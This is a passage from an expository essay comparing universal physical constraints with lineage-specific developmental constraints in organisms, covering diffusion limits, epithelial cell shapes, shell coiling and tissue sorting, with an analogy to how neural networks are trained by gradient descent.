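# Universal physical constraints and lineage-specific developmental constraints, in organisms and in trained neural networks

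## The distinction between universal and lineage-specific constraints

In evolutionary biology, a constraint is anything that limits or biases the forms organisms can take. Some constraints are universal. An animal the size of a dog cannot supply its inner tissues with oxygen by diffusion alone, because oxygen diffuses slowly over long distances through any wet tissue. The same limit applies to squid and to species not yet discovered. Other constraints are specific to a lineage. A giraffe has seven neck vertebrae, as do mice and nearly all other mammals. Nothing in physics favours this number, and a swan has more than twenty while a frog has one. The mammalian number comes from the way mammal embryos develop, and the constraint applies only to mammals.

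A universal constraint, such as the diffusion limit, follows from physics, geometry or the generic properties of materials, so it applies to every lineage (a line of descent, such as the mammals or the flowering plants) that meets its conditions. A lineage-specific constraint, such as the one on the neck, follows from developmental machinery that one group has inherited. A similar distinction is useful for artificial neural networks, which also acquire their structure through a long series of small changes. People who study them would like to know which features any such process would produce and which come from the way a particular network was trained.

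### The 1985 definition

Most of the biological vocabulary goes back to *Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (1985), a review that the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith wrote with eight colleagues. They defined a developmental constraint as "a bias on the production of variant phenotypes", or a limit on how far phenotypes can vary, caused by the structure, character, composition or dynamics of the developmental system. A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. In *Two Concepts of Constraint*, the philosopher Amundson (1994) called this the standard definition. In *The logic of monsters*, Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024) still start from it, but they object that nobody can identify a bias without some idea of what unbiased development would look like.

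Because the definition uses the word "bias", a constraint need not make a form impossible; the embryos of some group may just produce it rarely, or produce another form far more often. The definition also concerns what development produces before natural selection acts on it. Pere Alberch, one of the nine authors, had already made this distinction in a 1980 paper, reprinted in Rasskin-Gutman and De Renzi's *Pere Alberch* (2009). He wrote that selection may pick the winner of a game, but "development non-randomly selects the players".

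Biologists have often misunderstood each other about constraints because, as Amundson's paper explains, they use the word in two senses. Someone who studies adaptation usually begins with a model of the best possible design and notices a constraint when the animal falls short of it. For example, a bird may keep choosing the poorer of two food sources because it cannot tell them apart by sight, and the biologist then adds that inability to the model as a constraint. An embryologist starts from the forms themselves and asks which ones the mechanisms of growth can generate. Amundson calls the first kind constraint on adaptation and the second constraint on form, which is the kind the 1985 definition describes. A constraint on form may not harm the animal, since it might never have needed the forms its embryos cannot produce.

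*From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, by Brigandt, describes how the term "constraint" lost some of its prominence in the 1990s to "evolvability", the capacity to generate heritable and viable variation. One explanation is that biologists had used constraint only to criticize accounts centred on selection, without offering an alternative. Brigandt sees some truth in this but thinks it is the poorer account of the history, because biologists in the 1980s were already using the concept to explain how development makes changes of form possible. On this view, constraint and evolvability are aspects of one phenomenon. That seems right, because if development produces some variants more readily than others, the same bias can block some evolutionary changes and make others easier.

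### Universal and local

Maynard Smith and his colleagues also divided constraints by how widely they apply. *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints* (Menser, 2003) describes their scheme in detail. Their example of a universal constraint is the law of the lever. A change in a limb's shape that makes its end move faster also makes it push with less force, unless something else compensates. The same law applies to a horse's leg, a crab's claw and a crowbar.

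They called constraints of limited range "local". A local constraint arises from a particular feature of the organisms in one group. Their example is palms, which belong to the monocotyledons, a large plant group that also includes grasses and lilies. Monocotyledons lack secondary thickening, the process by which an oak's trunk grows wider. Palm trunks therefore stay much the same width from bottom to top and usually do not branch.

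Some palms do branch, but Maynard Smith and his colleagues did not think that this refuted the constraint. In their view, local constraints can usually be broken, with varying difficulty, and a constraint that makes one evolutionary path more likely than another can affect the outcome even when both remain possible. This is reasonable, but if a few exceptions do not count against a local constraint, a biologist who proposes one has to say how many exceptions would.

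Menser counts four sources of constraint in the 1985 paper. One is physics and the properties of materials, as with the lever. Another is the behaviour of complex systems in general, which includes the observation that a given type of cell can turn into only a few other types, so development follows a branching path. A third is the genetic system, which can bias which variants arise. The last is the set of developmental pathways that a particular group has evolved, which is what most biologists mean by the term. Only physics and materials yield fully universal constraints. Maynard Smith and his colleagues treated "universal" and "local" as the two ends of a continuum.

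### Morphospace

Both kinds of constraint leave gaps among the forms that exist, and biologists picture those gaps with a morphospace, a space whose axes are measurements of form. For a coiled shell, the axes might measure how quickly the tube widens and how far each turn shifts along the line it coils around. Each point is then a shell shape, whether or not anyone has found a shell like it. Actual forms cluster in such spaces, with large empty regions between the clusters.

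Alberch proposed a thought experiment, recounted by Amundson, to test whether selection or development explains the empty regions. The members of one cluster, such as a species of fruit fly, mate at random for many generations without competition, while chemicals raise their mutation rate as far as possible. The experimenter records the embryos that die as well as those that live. If selection caused the gaps, the descendants should spread out and fill them smoothly. If development caused them, most should remain, with a few small new clusters where unfit forms had previously died out. Alberch expected the gaps to remain. Nobody could run the experiment in full, and Cao and colleagues point out that selection would still act inside the embryo, since embryos with badly matched parts die.

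In a morphospace, a universal constraint should leave the same region empty for every lineage that meets its conditions, while a lineage-specific constraint should leave a region empty for one group. Other groups may still occupy that region, as swans occupy the region of long necks with many bones.

### Physics and history before 1985

The classic work on physical constraints is *On Growth and Form* by the Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson (1917). Thompson set out to explain the shapes of organisms as engineers and physicists explain other shapes, by the forces that act on them and the geometry of their growth. Jarron (2017), in *Cell and tissue, shell and bone, leaf and flower*, quotes a line that conveys the spirit of this approach: "the harmony of the world is made manifest in Form and Number". For example, a nautilus shell grows only at its open end and keeps the same proportions as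 it gets larger. Those two conditions are enough to produce a logarithmic spiral, whatever the animal's genes.

Thompson also compared whole bodies. He drew a porcupinefish on a square grid, bent the grid smoothly, and got something very close to the outline of an ocean sunfish. If one overall change in growth can turn one body into another, it may be a mistake to explain each fin and jaw separately. His approach is much worse at explaining evolutionary history. We can work out from the geometry of the spiral what a shell that grows this way must look like, but not why snails have shells and most slugs do not.

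In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin brought attention to the role of history. They criticised the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a useful purpose for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that necessarily form when an architect sets a dome on rounded arches. Artists filled the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice with fine mosaics, but nobody built the arches to make room for the mosaics.

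Gould and Lewontin offered two sorts of constraint as alternatives to explaining traits as adaptations. Phyletic constraints are the legacy of ancestry. Human beings, for example, are poorly designed for standing upright because so much of the body evolved for walking on four legs. Gould and Lewontin included developmental constraints in this category because the early stages of an embryo are very hard to alter without ruining what comes later. Architectural constraints, an idea they took from the German palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, are by-products of materials and design that were never adaptations to anything. Seilacher had found the same pattern of diverging lines throughout the molluscs and in the unrelated brachiopods, sometimes as ribs and sometimes as colour. Some of the clams with the coloured pattern live buried in sediment, where nothing can see it. A simple computer simulation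 can produce the pattern from interference between regularly spaced centres in the growing tissue.

The 1985 paper rearranged this scheme. As Menser notes, it counted architectural constraints as a type of developmental constraint, since physics and materials act on the organism while it develops. The paper thus uses "developmental" for the whole subject, and a developmental constraint may be universal or local. Readers who come to it from Gould and Lewontin can easily miss the change.

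### Gilbert's three classes

*Developmental Biology* (Gilbert 2000), a standard textbook, uses a different classification that students have often met, dividing constraints into physical, morphogenetic and phyletic ones.

Gilbert's physical constraints correspond to universal constraints. They come from factors such as diffusion, hydraulics and the strength of tissues. No vertebrate has wheels, for example, because blood cannot circulate to an organ that rotates freely. His phyletic constraints correspond to lineage-specific ones. Adult vertebrates have almost no use for the notochord, a rod that runs along the back of the early embryo, but the embryo needs it to form the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord. Similarly, the chick's first kidney cannot concentrate urine, but the working kidney will not form without a bud that grows from it. Once one part depends on another in this way,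 the lineage cannot easily evolve a different way of developing.

Morphogenetic constraints, which are rules about how tissues form a structure, don't fit neatly into either category. For example, in some 300 million years of vertebrate limb evolution, no limb has appeared with a middle digit shorter than its neighbours or an upper arm made of two bones end to end. Gilbert suggests that the limb's skeleton may arise by reaction–diffusion, a process in which chemicals react and spread at different rates and so settle into spots or stripes. If so, the rule looks universal, because this process is generic and also occurs in non-living matter. But the rule is also lineage-specific, because vertebrates inherited limb buds that use this process, with particular molecules and in a bud of a particular size.

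Even the clearer classes of constraint can be hard to tell apart, as the limit on insect size shows. Gould and Lewontin invoke phyletic constraint to explain why no insect is as big as an elephant. Gilbert lists the five-foot mosquito under physical constraints, because its structure and fluid dynamics rule it out. Both classifications are defensible, because physics limits the size of a body with an external skeleton and air tubes for breathing, and ancestry explains why every insect has that body.

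### Source, scope and strength

Constraints differ in source (what causes them), scope (how many lineages they cover) and strength (how hard they are to break). Much of the trouble in distinguishing universal from lineage-specific constraints comes from treating these as one question, when an answer about one does not settle the others.

In the 1985 paper, Menser finds that the scope and strength of a constraint are independent criteria. Amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, mostly come in two mirror-image versions, called L and D, and the proteins of all existing species are made of the L version. No law of physics requires this, and both versions were present when life was young. Most likely some early organisms settled on one version and every later organism inherited it. It is unclear how strong the constraint is now. A feature can therefore be universal in scope without having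 a universal source, because all living things share an ancestor. The insects are the reverse case, since their constraint has a physical source but applies only to animals with a certain kind of body.

The source of a constraint needs the most care, because a form may be absent even though development can produce it. Wagner (2011) distinguishes constraints that result from natural selection from those that arise because a genotype and its mutants can produce only a small subset of forms. One-eyed zebrafish are Wagner's extreme example of selection, since laboratory mutations readily produce them but they die. Selection can also keep a population from changing its way of life. Menser cites the 1985 paper's example of the kangaroo, in which the first changes towards running on two legs would probably make the animal worse at leaping. This constraint also has exceptions, since tree kangaroos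 climb.

A constraint that began as an accident of ancestry can become very hard to undo once enough of the embryo depends on it. The mammalian neck is a strong constraint of this kind, while the constraint on palms is historical but weak, and that on the lever is physical and strong. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, attributes long periods without change to this dependence, because a mutation that disturbs a highly interconnected stage of development nearly always does harm elsewhere, and selection removes it.

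### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. The input, a photograph for instance, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers. In the simplest design each layer computes

h = σ(Wx + b)

where x is the list that comes in, W is a table of weights, b is a further list of weights, and σ is a fixed rule such as "replace every negative number with zero". The numbers in h are the layer's activations. The pattern of activations with which a network encodes an input is its representation of that input. The architecture is the plan of the whole: how many layers there are, how wide they are and what connects to what. People choose it before training begins.

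Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes smaller errors on a set of examples. For each example an objective, chosen in advance, scores how far the network's output is from the desired one, and the average of these scores is the loss. Write w for all the weights together, f(xᵢ; w) for the network's output on example i, yᵢ for the desired output and ℓ for the score. With N examples the loss is

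L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

If a network had just two weights, one could draw the loss L as a landscape, where each position is a pair of weights and the height of the ground is the loss. This is called the loss surface. The term is also used for real networks, which may have billions of weights, though intuitions about hills and valleys can mislead in so many dimensions. Architecture, data and objective together determine the surface, so changing any of them means training on a different one.

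The usual way down is gradient descent. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step against it lowers the loss. The update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

where t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. Take a single weight with loss (w − 3)², starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradient is 2(w − 3) = −6, so the weight moves to 0.6. There the gradient is −4.8, and the next step takes the weight to 1.08. The steps shrink as it closes in on 3. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples in place of the full set, which makes the path noisy.

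An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The simplest is plain gradient descent. The widely used Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Shampoo and Muon instead treat a layer's weights as a matrix. Two optimizers that start from the same point on the same loss surface can therefore take different routes and stop in different places.

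One reason they differ is curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. In the one-weight example the curvature is 2 everywhere. With many weights it depends on direction, as in a ravine with steep walls and a nearly flat floor. A step long enough to make progress along the floor may land high on the opposite wall. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, records the curvature in all directions at a given point. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is called the sharpness at that point.

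The last two choices in the training setup are the initial weights, which are usually random, and the order of the training examples. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, commonly determines both.

If researchers find the same property in all of a hundred trained networks, it might be like the lever, a consequence of features of the loss surface that any gradient-based training would meet. Or it might be more like the L amino acids. If all hundred networks used Adam, similar architectures and much the same text from the internet, the property could result from choices that one group of engineers copied from another. Unlike biologists, who can't rerun the history of the mammals, researchers can train a network again with a different optimizer or seed and keep everything else the same. This can help them distinguish properties that follow from the loss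 surface from those that depend on a particular optimizer, architecture, dataset or seed.

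## Constraints from size, diffusion and geometry

The diffusion limit that applies to dogs and squid can be derived from how molecules move. Physics and geometry also limit how much weight a leg can carry, how cells can fit together in a sheet, and what shape a shell can take when it grows only at its edge. Each of these constraints holds only under certain conditions, and lineages have often escaped a constraint by changing those conditions.

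### Diffusion

A dissolved molecule wanders because its neighbours keep knocking it about. Goldenberg (2024), in *Physical Principles in Biology*, treats this as a random walk. Along one line, the molecule takes a step of length δ every τ seconds, to the left or the right with equal chance. Its average displacement after n steps is zero. Its average squared displacement is not, because a step contributes δ² whichever way it goes, while the products of different steps cancel out on average. After a time t = nτ, therefore,

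⟨x²⟩ = nδ² = (δ²/τ)t = 2Dt

where D = δ²/2τ is the diffusion coefficient. Covering a typical distance L takes about

t ≈ L²/2D.

Diffusing ten times as far takes a hundred times as long. BioNumbers' *Diffusion coefficient of oxygen in water* gives a value of 2,000 µm² per second. With that value, oxygen takes about a fortieth of a second to cross a cell 10 µm wide, about 250 seconds to diffuse a millimetre, 7 hours to diffuse a centimetre and nearly eight years to diffuse a metre.

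Living tissue also uses up the oxygen on its way in. Take a ball of tissue of radius R that consumes oxygen at a rate Q per unit of volume, in water where the oxygen concentration is C₀. In a steady state, the oxygen that flows inward across any inner sphere of radius r must equal what the tissue inside that sphere consumes:

4πr² · D · dC/dr = (4/3)πr³ · Q.

Solving for the concentration C gives C(r) = C₀ − Q(R² − r²)/6D. The centre runs out of oxygen when the radius reaches

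R = √(6DC₀/Q),

a formula that *Sinks and Sources of Intracellular Nitrate in Gromiids* applies to some unusually large single-celled organisms.

The maximum width of a ball of tissue grows with the square root of the oxygen level, so five times as much oxygen should allow a ball only about 2.2 times as wide. The more detailed model in *Computational design of artificial supply networks for engineered human tissue* gives a similar ratio. In that model, the widest ball of human tissue that can keep all its cells supplied is just under 0.6 mm across in ordinary culture conditions, and about 1.3 mm with five times the oxygen. *A method for estimating the oxygen consumption rate in multicellular tumour spheroids* reports a limiting radius of 233 ± 22 µm for real tumour tissue grown as small balls. The diffusion limit varies between organisms because it depends on how fast the tissue respires.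 A jellyfish can be thick because most of it is jelly that uses very little oxygen.

Larger organisms also have more difficulty getting enough food. People often explain this by the ratio of surface to volume, since doubling an animal's length increases its surface fourfold but its volume eightfold. Caltech's *Some biological problems involving diffusion* points out that a cell in still water faces a stricter limit. A larger cell depletes a thicker layer of water around itself, so its supply grows only with its radius while its needs grow with its volume. By this estimate, a cell of radius 10 µm could collect the phosphorus it needs to double in about 8 minutes, while a cell ten times as wide would take about 14 hours.

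### Ways past the diffusion limit

The limit applies where tissue respires and oxygen reaches it only by diffusion through still water or wet tissue, but a lineage can change any of these conditions.

The simplest solution is to keep every cell close to the outside. According to *Bodily Complexity*, animals on the earliest branches of the animal tree have body shapes that keep diffusion distances short. Insects instead carry air into their bodies through tubes. Based on the figure in BioNumbers' *Diffusion coefficient of oxygen in air*, oxygen diffuses about 10,000 times faster in air than in water, so it covers a centimetre in a few seconds.

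Most large organisms move fluid around instead of relying on diffusion. *The Evolution of Large Organism Size* (Pierce, 2025) reviews how different lineages do this. Cells wider than about 100 µm stir their contents with motor proteins, which is how the green alga *Caulerpa* can grow to 2.8 metres as a single cell. Slime moulds squeeze fluid back and forth through a network of veins, and small nematode worms stir their body fluid by wriggling. Vertebrates have hearts and closed vessels. Land plants have separate tissues for carrying water and sugar, without which they would have stayed a few centimetres tall. Kelps are only distant relatives of land plants but evolved similar sugar-carrying tubes, in which one study measured an average flow of 430 mm an hour.

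These systems also have limits. The slime mould's pumping, for instance, works less well as its network grows. Pierce concludes that the way a lineage moves its fluids is closely linked to its body plan, so its members inherit it as a constraint. Although diffusion follows the same law in every lineage, the size at which the next limit appears depends on ancestry.

Experiments on yeast show how the diffusion limit affects a newly multicellular lineage. Bozdag, Libby and colleagues (2021), in *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, deleted a gene so that daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, forming clusters called snowflake yeast. Only cells near the surface could respire, an average of 28% of each cluster, or 56% with extra oxygen. After 145 days of daily selection for large clusters, those with plenty of oxygen had become 97% larger on average, and those that could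 not use oxygen had become 93% larger. Clusters that depended on oxygen but had only a moderate supply barely changed. They could still become big, but big clusters grew more slowly because so many of their cells were short of oxygen, and this favoured small clusters despite the daily selection for size. Yeast that did not respire escaped the oxygen limit, though food still had to reach its inner cells.

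*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (Narayanasamy, Bingham and colleagues, 2025) reports that large yeast clusters can get enough food without any organ for supplying it. The clusters were millimetres across, although diffusion alone should have fed only about 50 µm. They grew slowly on solid agar, as expected, but exponentially in liquid. The yeast turned glucose into ethanol and carbon dioxide, which made the nearby liquid lighter. This liquid rose out of the top of the cluster and drew fresh liquid in at the sides.

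Turning the chamber upside down reversed the flow, which confirmed that gravity was driving it. Dead clusters produced no flow, and neither did live clusters without glucose or broken-off pieces below a certain size. Small clusters did produce a flow when heaped together. Still water is one of the conditions of the limit, and the clusters removed it simply by being large and active, without first having to evolve a pump.

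### Weight and space

Size also makes it harder for an animal to hold itself up, as Galileo explained in 1638. If an animal doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, but the cross-section of its leg bones is only four times as large, so each square centimetre of bone must carry twice the load. To keep that load the same, bone thickness has to grow as the 3/2 power of the animal's length, so an animal twice as long needs leg bones about 2.8 times as thick.

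The five-foot mosquito that Gilbert rules out is an extreme case. Scaling a 6 mm mosquito up about 250-fold in each dimension would increase its weight about 16 million times but the cross-section of its legs only 62,500 times, so each unit of cross-section would bear 250 times the load. This assumes that the animal keeps its proportions and materials and stands on land. An elephant has thick, straight legs to carry its weight, and a whale has water to support it.

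Space alone limits how plants can branch. *Constraints of space in plant development* (Prusinkiewicz and Barbier de Reuille, 2010) describes a tree that grows two new branches from every tip each season, all of equal length l. After n seasons it has 2ⁿ tips, spread over a hemisphere of radius nl at most, whose area is 2πn²l². The tree has 1,024 tips on about 630 l² after ten seasons, but over a million on about 2,500 l² after twenty, and they no longer fit. Any plant that branches like this must eventually make its later branches shorter or let the crowded ones fail.

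### How cells fit together in a sheet

An epithelium is a sheet of tightly joined cells, such as skin or the lining of the gut. Seen from above, its cells look like irregular polygons with very nearly six sides on average.

This average follows from a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Count the corners V, the walls E and the regions F of the sheet, with the space outside it as one extra region. For any connected network drawn on a flat surface,

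V − E + F = 2.

Suppose that three walls meet at every corner. Each wall has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Putting this into Euler's formula gives F = 2 + E/3. Each wall borders two regions, so the average number of sides is

2E/F = 6E/(E + 6),

which approaches 6 as the sheet grows. If four walls met at every corner, as in a grid of square tiles, the same steps would give an average approaching 4.

A sheet with equal numbers of four-sided and eight-sided cells would also satisfy the formula, so an average of six does not mean that any cell has six sides. Biologists long assumed that cells in these sheets tend towards hexagons because hexagons pack well, as in a honeycomb. Gibson, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *The emergence of geometric order in proliferating metazoan epithelia*, proposed that the mix of shapes comes from cell division. They studied the tissue that becomes a fruit fly's wing,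 which grows from about 20 cells to about 50,000 in four days. In their time-lapse films, the cells kept the same neighbours, and at least 94% of divisions left the two daughter cells sharing a new wall.

They turned these observations into a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. When a cell divides, each daughter receives at least two of the mother's corners, and each remaining corner goes to one or the other at random. The new wall gives each daughter two more corners. Neighbouring cells also divide, and their new walls add an average of one side to each cell. A six-sided cell, for example, has two corners to assign at random. Its daughters start with four, five or six sides, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and then gain one.

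If the model repeats this step, the mix of shapes settles within about eight rounds of division, whatever the starting shapes. Gibson and colleagues compared this mix with counts from the fly wing, the tail skin of frog tadpoles, and *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish.

| Sides | Model | Fly (2,172 cells) | Frog (1,051 cells) | *Hydra* (602 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
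| 5 | 28.9% | 27.9% | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| 6 | 46.4% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| 7 | 20.8% | 20.1% | 18.2% | 20.8% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 9 or more | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

This is a close match for a model with no adjustable parameters. It fails to predict the four-sided cells because it assumes that every cell gains exactly one side per round, when some real cells gain none. It also predicts that cells about to divide should average seven sides, and in the fly they averaged 6.99. When the researchers forced small patches of cells to divide while their neighbours did not, the dividing cells at the edge of the patch had fewer sides than usual, as the model predicted.

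The percentages of cells with each number of sides are less universal than the average. Gibson and colleagues tried other rules of division in their model, and the average stayed at six sides each time. When each cell shared its corners as equally as possible between its daughters, every cell became a hexagon. When each cell divided through two non-adjacent sides chosen at random, pentagons and hexagons each made up 37% of the cells.

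A good match between a model and real tissue does not prove that cells divide by the model's rule. In *Mechanisms of Regulating Cell Topology in Proliferating Epithelia*, simulations that included cell rearrangement gave similar, mostly hexagonal mixtures of cell shapes under three different rules for placing the new wall. *Topological Progression in Proliferating Epithelia Is Driven by a Unique Variation* (Sánchez-Gutiérrez, Sáez and colleagues, 2013) compared two close stages of growth and questioned whether the mixture is fixed.

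Even so, similar mixtures occur in organisms other than animals. Gibson and colleagues cite old counts from plant skin in which 47.4% of cells were hexagons, and *Cells tile a flat plane by controlling geometries during morphogenesis of Pyropia* reports a distribution in a seaweed much like the fly's. Animal cells pinch in two, while plant cells build a new wall across the middle, so these groups probably did not all inherit one way of dividing. It is more likely that any sheet whose cells stay in place and divide roughly in half ends up near this mixture.

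A tissue can depart from the average of six only if four or more cells meet at some corners, or if it has a great deal of edge, as a narrow strip does. It can avoid the mixture more easily, if its cells divide differently or move. The cells of an insect's retina, for example, settle into a regular array.

### Shells that grow at the edge

A snail cannot stretch its shell once it has hardened, so it adds new material around the opening. Suppose that it always adds in proportion to the size the shell has already reached. As the shell turns through a small angle dθ, its distance r from the axis then grows by a fixed fraction of itself:

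dr = k r dθ, and so r = r₀e^(kθ).

This is the logarithmic spiral of Thompson's nautilus. Every full turn multiplies the radius by the same factor, W = e^(2πk). If W is 2, successive turns lie at 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm from the centre, whereas those of a coiled rope would lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm. The older part of the shell is therefore a smaller copy of the newer part. The shell coils only if the animal adds material faster on one side of the opening than on the other. If it adds the same amount all round, the shell grows into a straight cone.

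Unrelated groups should evolve such a simple rule independently. *Circular 173*, a study of fossil nautiloids, notes that shells coiled in a single plane arose independently in snails, in cephalopods such as the nautilus, in brachiopods and in the single-celled foraminifera.

Real shells follow the rule only roughly. *Going round the twist* (2021) tested it on 176 fossil and modern shells from 25 species of snails and their relatives. The usual model assumes that the shell keeps its proportions and grows exponentially, and that the outside follows the shape of the inside. These assumptions failed in all 25 species. In a simple cone, width grows in direct proportion to length. *A universal power law for modelling the growth and form of teeth* measured shells, including a nautilus, in which the tube's width grew only as the 0.37 to 0.88 power of its length, yet the shells still appeared to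 form logarithmic spirals. A spiral is therefore weak evidence that every part of a shell grew in constant proportion.

### Raup's shell morphospace

The palaeontologist David Raup, who later co-wrote the 1985 review, used this geometry to draw the best-known morphospace in biology. *Geometric analysis of shell coiling* (Raup 1966) describes a shell by the shape of its opening and three numbers. W is the factor by which the shell expands with each turn. D is the distance from the axis to the inner edge of the opening, divided by the distance to its outer edge. T measures how far the coil moves along its axis as it turns. For shells with a circular opening, W, D and T are the axes of a three-dimensional space, and a computer can draw the shell at any point in it. A flat coil like that of a nautilus has T = 0, a tall snail has a high T, and each half of a clam shell has a very high W.

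Known species occupy only a few parts of the block, leaving most of it empty. Geometry allows the missing shells, since the computer can draw them. Raup explained one of the gaps mechanically. Clams and brachiopods have two shells joined by a hinge, and the hinge cannot work if each turn overlaps the one before. In a flat coil, the previous turn reaches out to 1/W of the present outer radius, so the turns avoid overlapping only if D is at least 1/W. If D is 0.1, for example, W must be 10 or more. This explanation is persuasive because clams and brachiopods are not closely related, yet neither group occupies the region where turns overlap.

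Okabe and Yoshimura (2017), in *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails*, propose the more general explanation that natural shells make the best use of their material. Their result depends heavily on how wall thickness changes with shell size. If thickness grows in proportion to size, the best design would be a coil tighter than any real animal could have. *Evolutionary tradeoffs, Pareto optimality and the morphology of ammonite shells* attributes the shell shapes of the extinct ammonites and their relatives to trade-offs, in which a shell that improves at one task gets worse at another.

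All of these explanations rely on selection, and they predict fairly well where shells are found. They do not test whether snail or clam embryos could produce the missing forms. Raup, in a passage quoted in *Morphospace, Responsibility and The Ethics of Form*, assumed that "each parameter is independent of the others" and that every combination was possible. If a growing animal cannot change W without also changing T, part of the block could be empty because of development. An experiment like the one Alberch imagined would help to decide, but for now the evidence for selection is stronger, especially for the hinge.

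Some shells do not fit in the block. The ammonite *Didymoceras* began as a regular coil and then broke away from it, probably because the animal rotated inside its shell as it grew. *The Bio-Geometry of Shells* (Texas Tech University, 2021) describes how its relative *Nipponites* did this repeatedly and ended up as a tangle with no axis of coiling. Both still grew only at the opening, but they stopped adding material in the same proportions around it, and geometry requires a regular spiral only when those proportions stay the same.

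## Constraints from the physical behaviour of tissue

The geometry of growth at an edge limits the shells a snail can build, but it doesn't describe the soft tissue that builds them. This tissue sticks to itself and to its surroundings, and it can flow or buckle under load. As a result, an embryo forms some shapes readily and others hardly at all.

### Generic and genetic mechanisms

Newman and Comper (1990), in *'Generic' physical mechanisms of morphogenesis and pattern formation*, divided the processes that shape embryos into two classes. Generic mechanisms are physical processes that work in both living and non-living matter, such as surface tension, gravity, viscous flow and reaction–diffusion. Genetic mechanisms are highly evolved processes in which several particular molecules work together like the parts of a machine, as motor proteins do when they move a cell. The names are a little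 misleading, because genes also influence generic mechanisms by affecting how sticky or stiff a tissue is.

Frogs' eggs seem able to use either kind of mechanism for the same job. Soon after fertilization, the outer layer of the egg turns by about 30° relative to the core, and this turn determines which side of the embryo becomes its back. In 1948 the embryologists Ancel and Vintemberger proposed that the outer layer comes loose and slips round under gravity. Gravity can do the job, because if ultraviolet light stops the normal turn, tilting the egg lets its heavy contents shift, and the embryo still forms a back and a belly. But when other researchers held the outer layer still in gelatin, the core rotated 30° up one side, against gravity, so the egg must also have its own way of producing the turn, probably using protein fibres called microtubules.

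Newman and Comper suggest that gravity played this role first, and that the microtubule mechanism evolved later because it was more dependable. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that gravity is sufficient. They don't show which mechanism came first. Newman and Comper also thought that evolution could produce molecular mechanisms that oppose the physical tendencies of tissue, but would more often produce ones that reinforce them. On that view, a generic process is a developmental constraint in the 1985 sense.

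### Cells that sort like oil and water

In 1939 the embryologist Johannes Holtfreter found that when he placed two different embryonic tissues in contact, the same one always spread over the other and enclosed it. When he separated the cells of two tissues and mixed them, they gradually sorted themselves out, and the same tissue again ended up on the outside. Malcolm Steinberg later explained this by treating tissues as liquids that do not mix (Hutson and Ma, 2008, *Mechanical aspects of developmental biology*). Cells can slip past one another, as molecules do in a liquid, and they settle into the arrangement with the least surface energy.

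We can work out the possible arrangements from how strongly the cells stick. Let W_AA be the energy needed to pull apart a unit area of contact between two A cells, and define W_BB and W_AB in the same way. Cutting through a lump of A costs W_AA per unit area and creates two free surfaces, so each has a surface tension of

γ_A = W_AA/2,

and likewise γ_B = W_BB/2. To make a boundary between A and B, one creates a free surface of each and presses them together, which gives back W_AB. The tension of that boundary is therefore

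γ_AB = (W_AA + W_BB)/2 − W_AB.

Suppose A is the more cohesive tissue. B spreads all the way round A if covering A's surface saves more energy than the two new surfaces add, that is, if γ_A > γ_B + γ_AB. Substituting the expressions above reduces this to W_AB > W_BB, so B encloses A when B cells stick to A cells more strongly than to one another. The outcomes for W_AA = 10 and W_BB = 4, in arbitrary units, are as follows.

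| W_AB | γ_AB | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | The cells mix |
| 6 | 1 | B encloses A |
| 2 | 5 | B covers part of A |
| 0 | 7 | The tissues stay apart |

No value of W_AB puts the more cohesive tissue on the outside, because A cells would have to stick to B cells more strongly than to one another, and then the two would mix. Physics imposes this constraint on any cells that can move freely enough to reach the lowest energy. The lineage sets the strengths of adhesion, largely through cell-surface proteins called cadherins. Hutson and Ma describe experiments in which researchers engineered cells to make cadherin. The surface tension of a clump was directly proportional to the number of cadherin molecules per cell, and cells with less cadherin enclosed those with more.

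A drop of oil can engulf a drop of water in 0.9 seconds, while chick retina takes about two days to spread over a piece of chick heart. Cells also crawl and contract, unlike molecules of oil, so one might doubt that surface tension makes tissues spread. In response, Newman and Comper describe an experiment without living cells. A drop of collagen, the main protein of connective tissue, contains latex beads the size of cells. When it lies next to a second drop containing fibronectin, a sticky protein, the beads and the collagen around them move along the second drop within about five minutes.

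This shows that surface forces can move material through something like embryonic tissue, but not how much embryos rely on them. Hutson and Ma acknowledge that mixing separated cells in a dish is an artificial test, because cells in an embryo start out in a definite arrangement. Adhesion is also hard to measure inside a living embryo. The evidence that cadherins control sorting in embryos is less direct, and comes mainly from the defects that result when researchers disrupt cadherins.

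### Loops of the gut

The intestine of a vertebrate embryo starts as a straight tube. A thin sheet of tissue, the mesentery, connects it to the body wall along its whole length. The tube grows much faster than the sheet and folds into loops. The number and shape of these loops hardly vary within a species, and a chick embryo has nine on its twelfth day in the egg.

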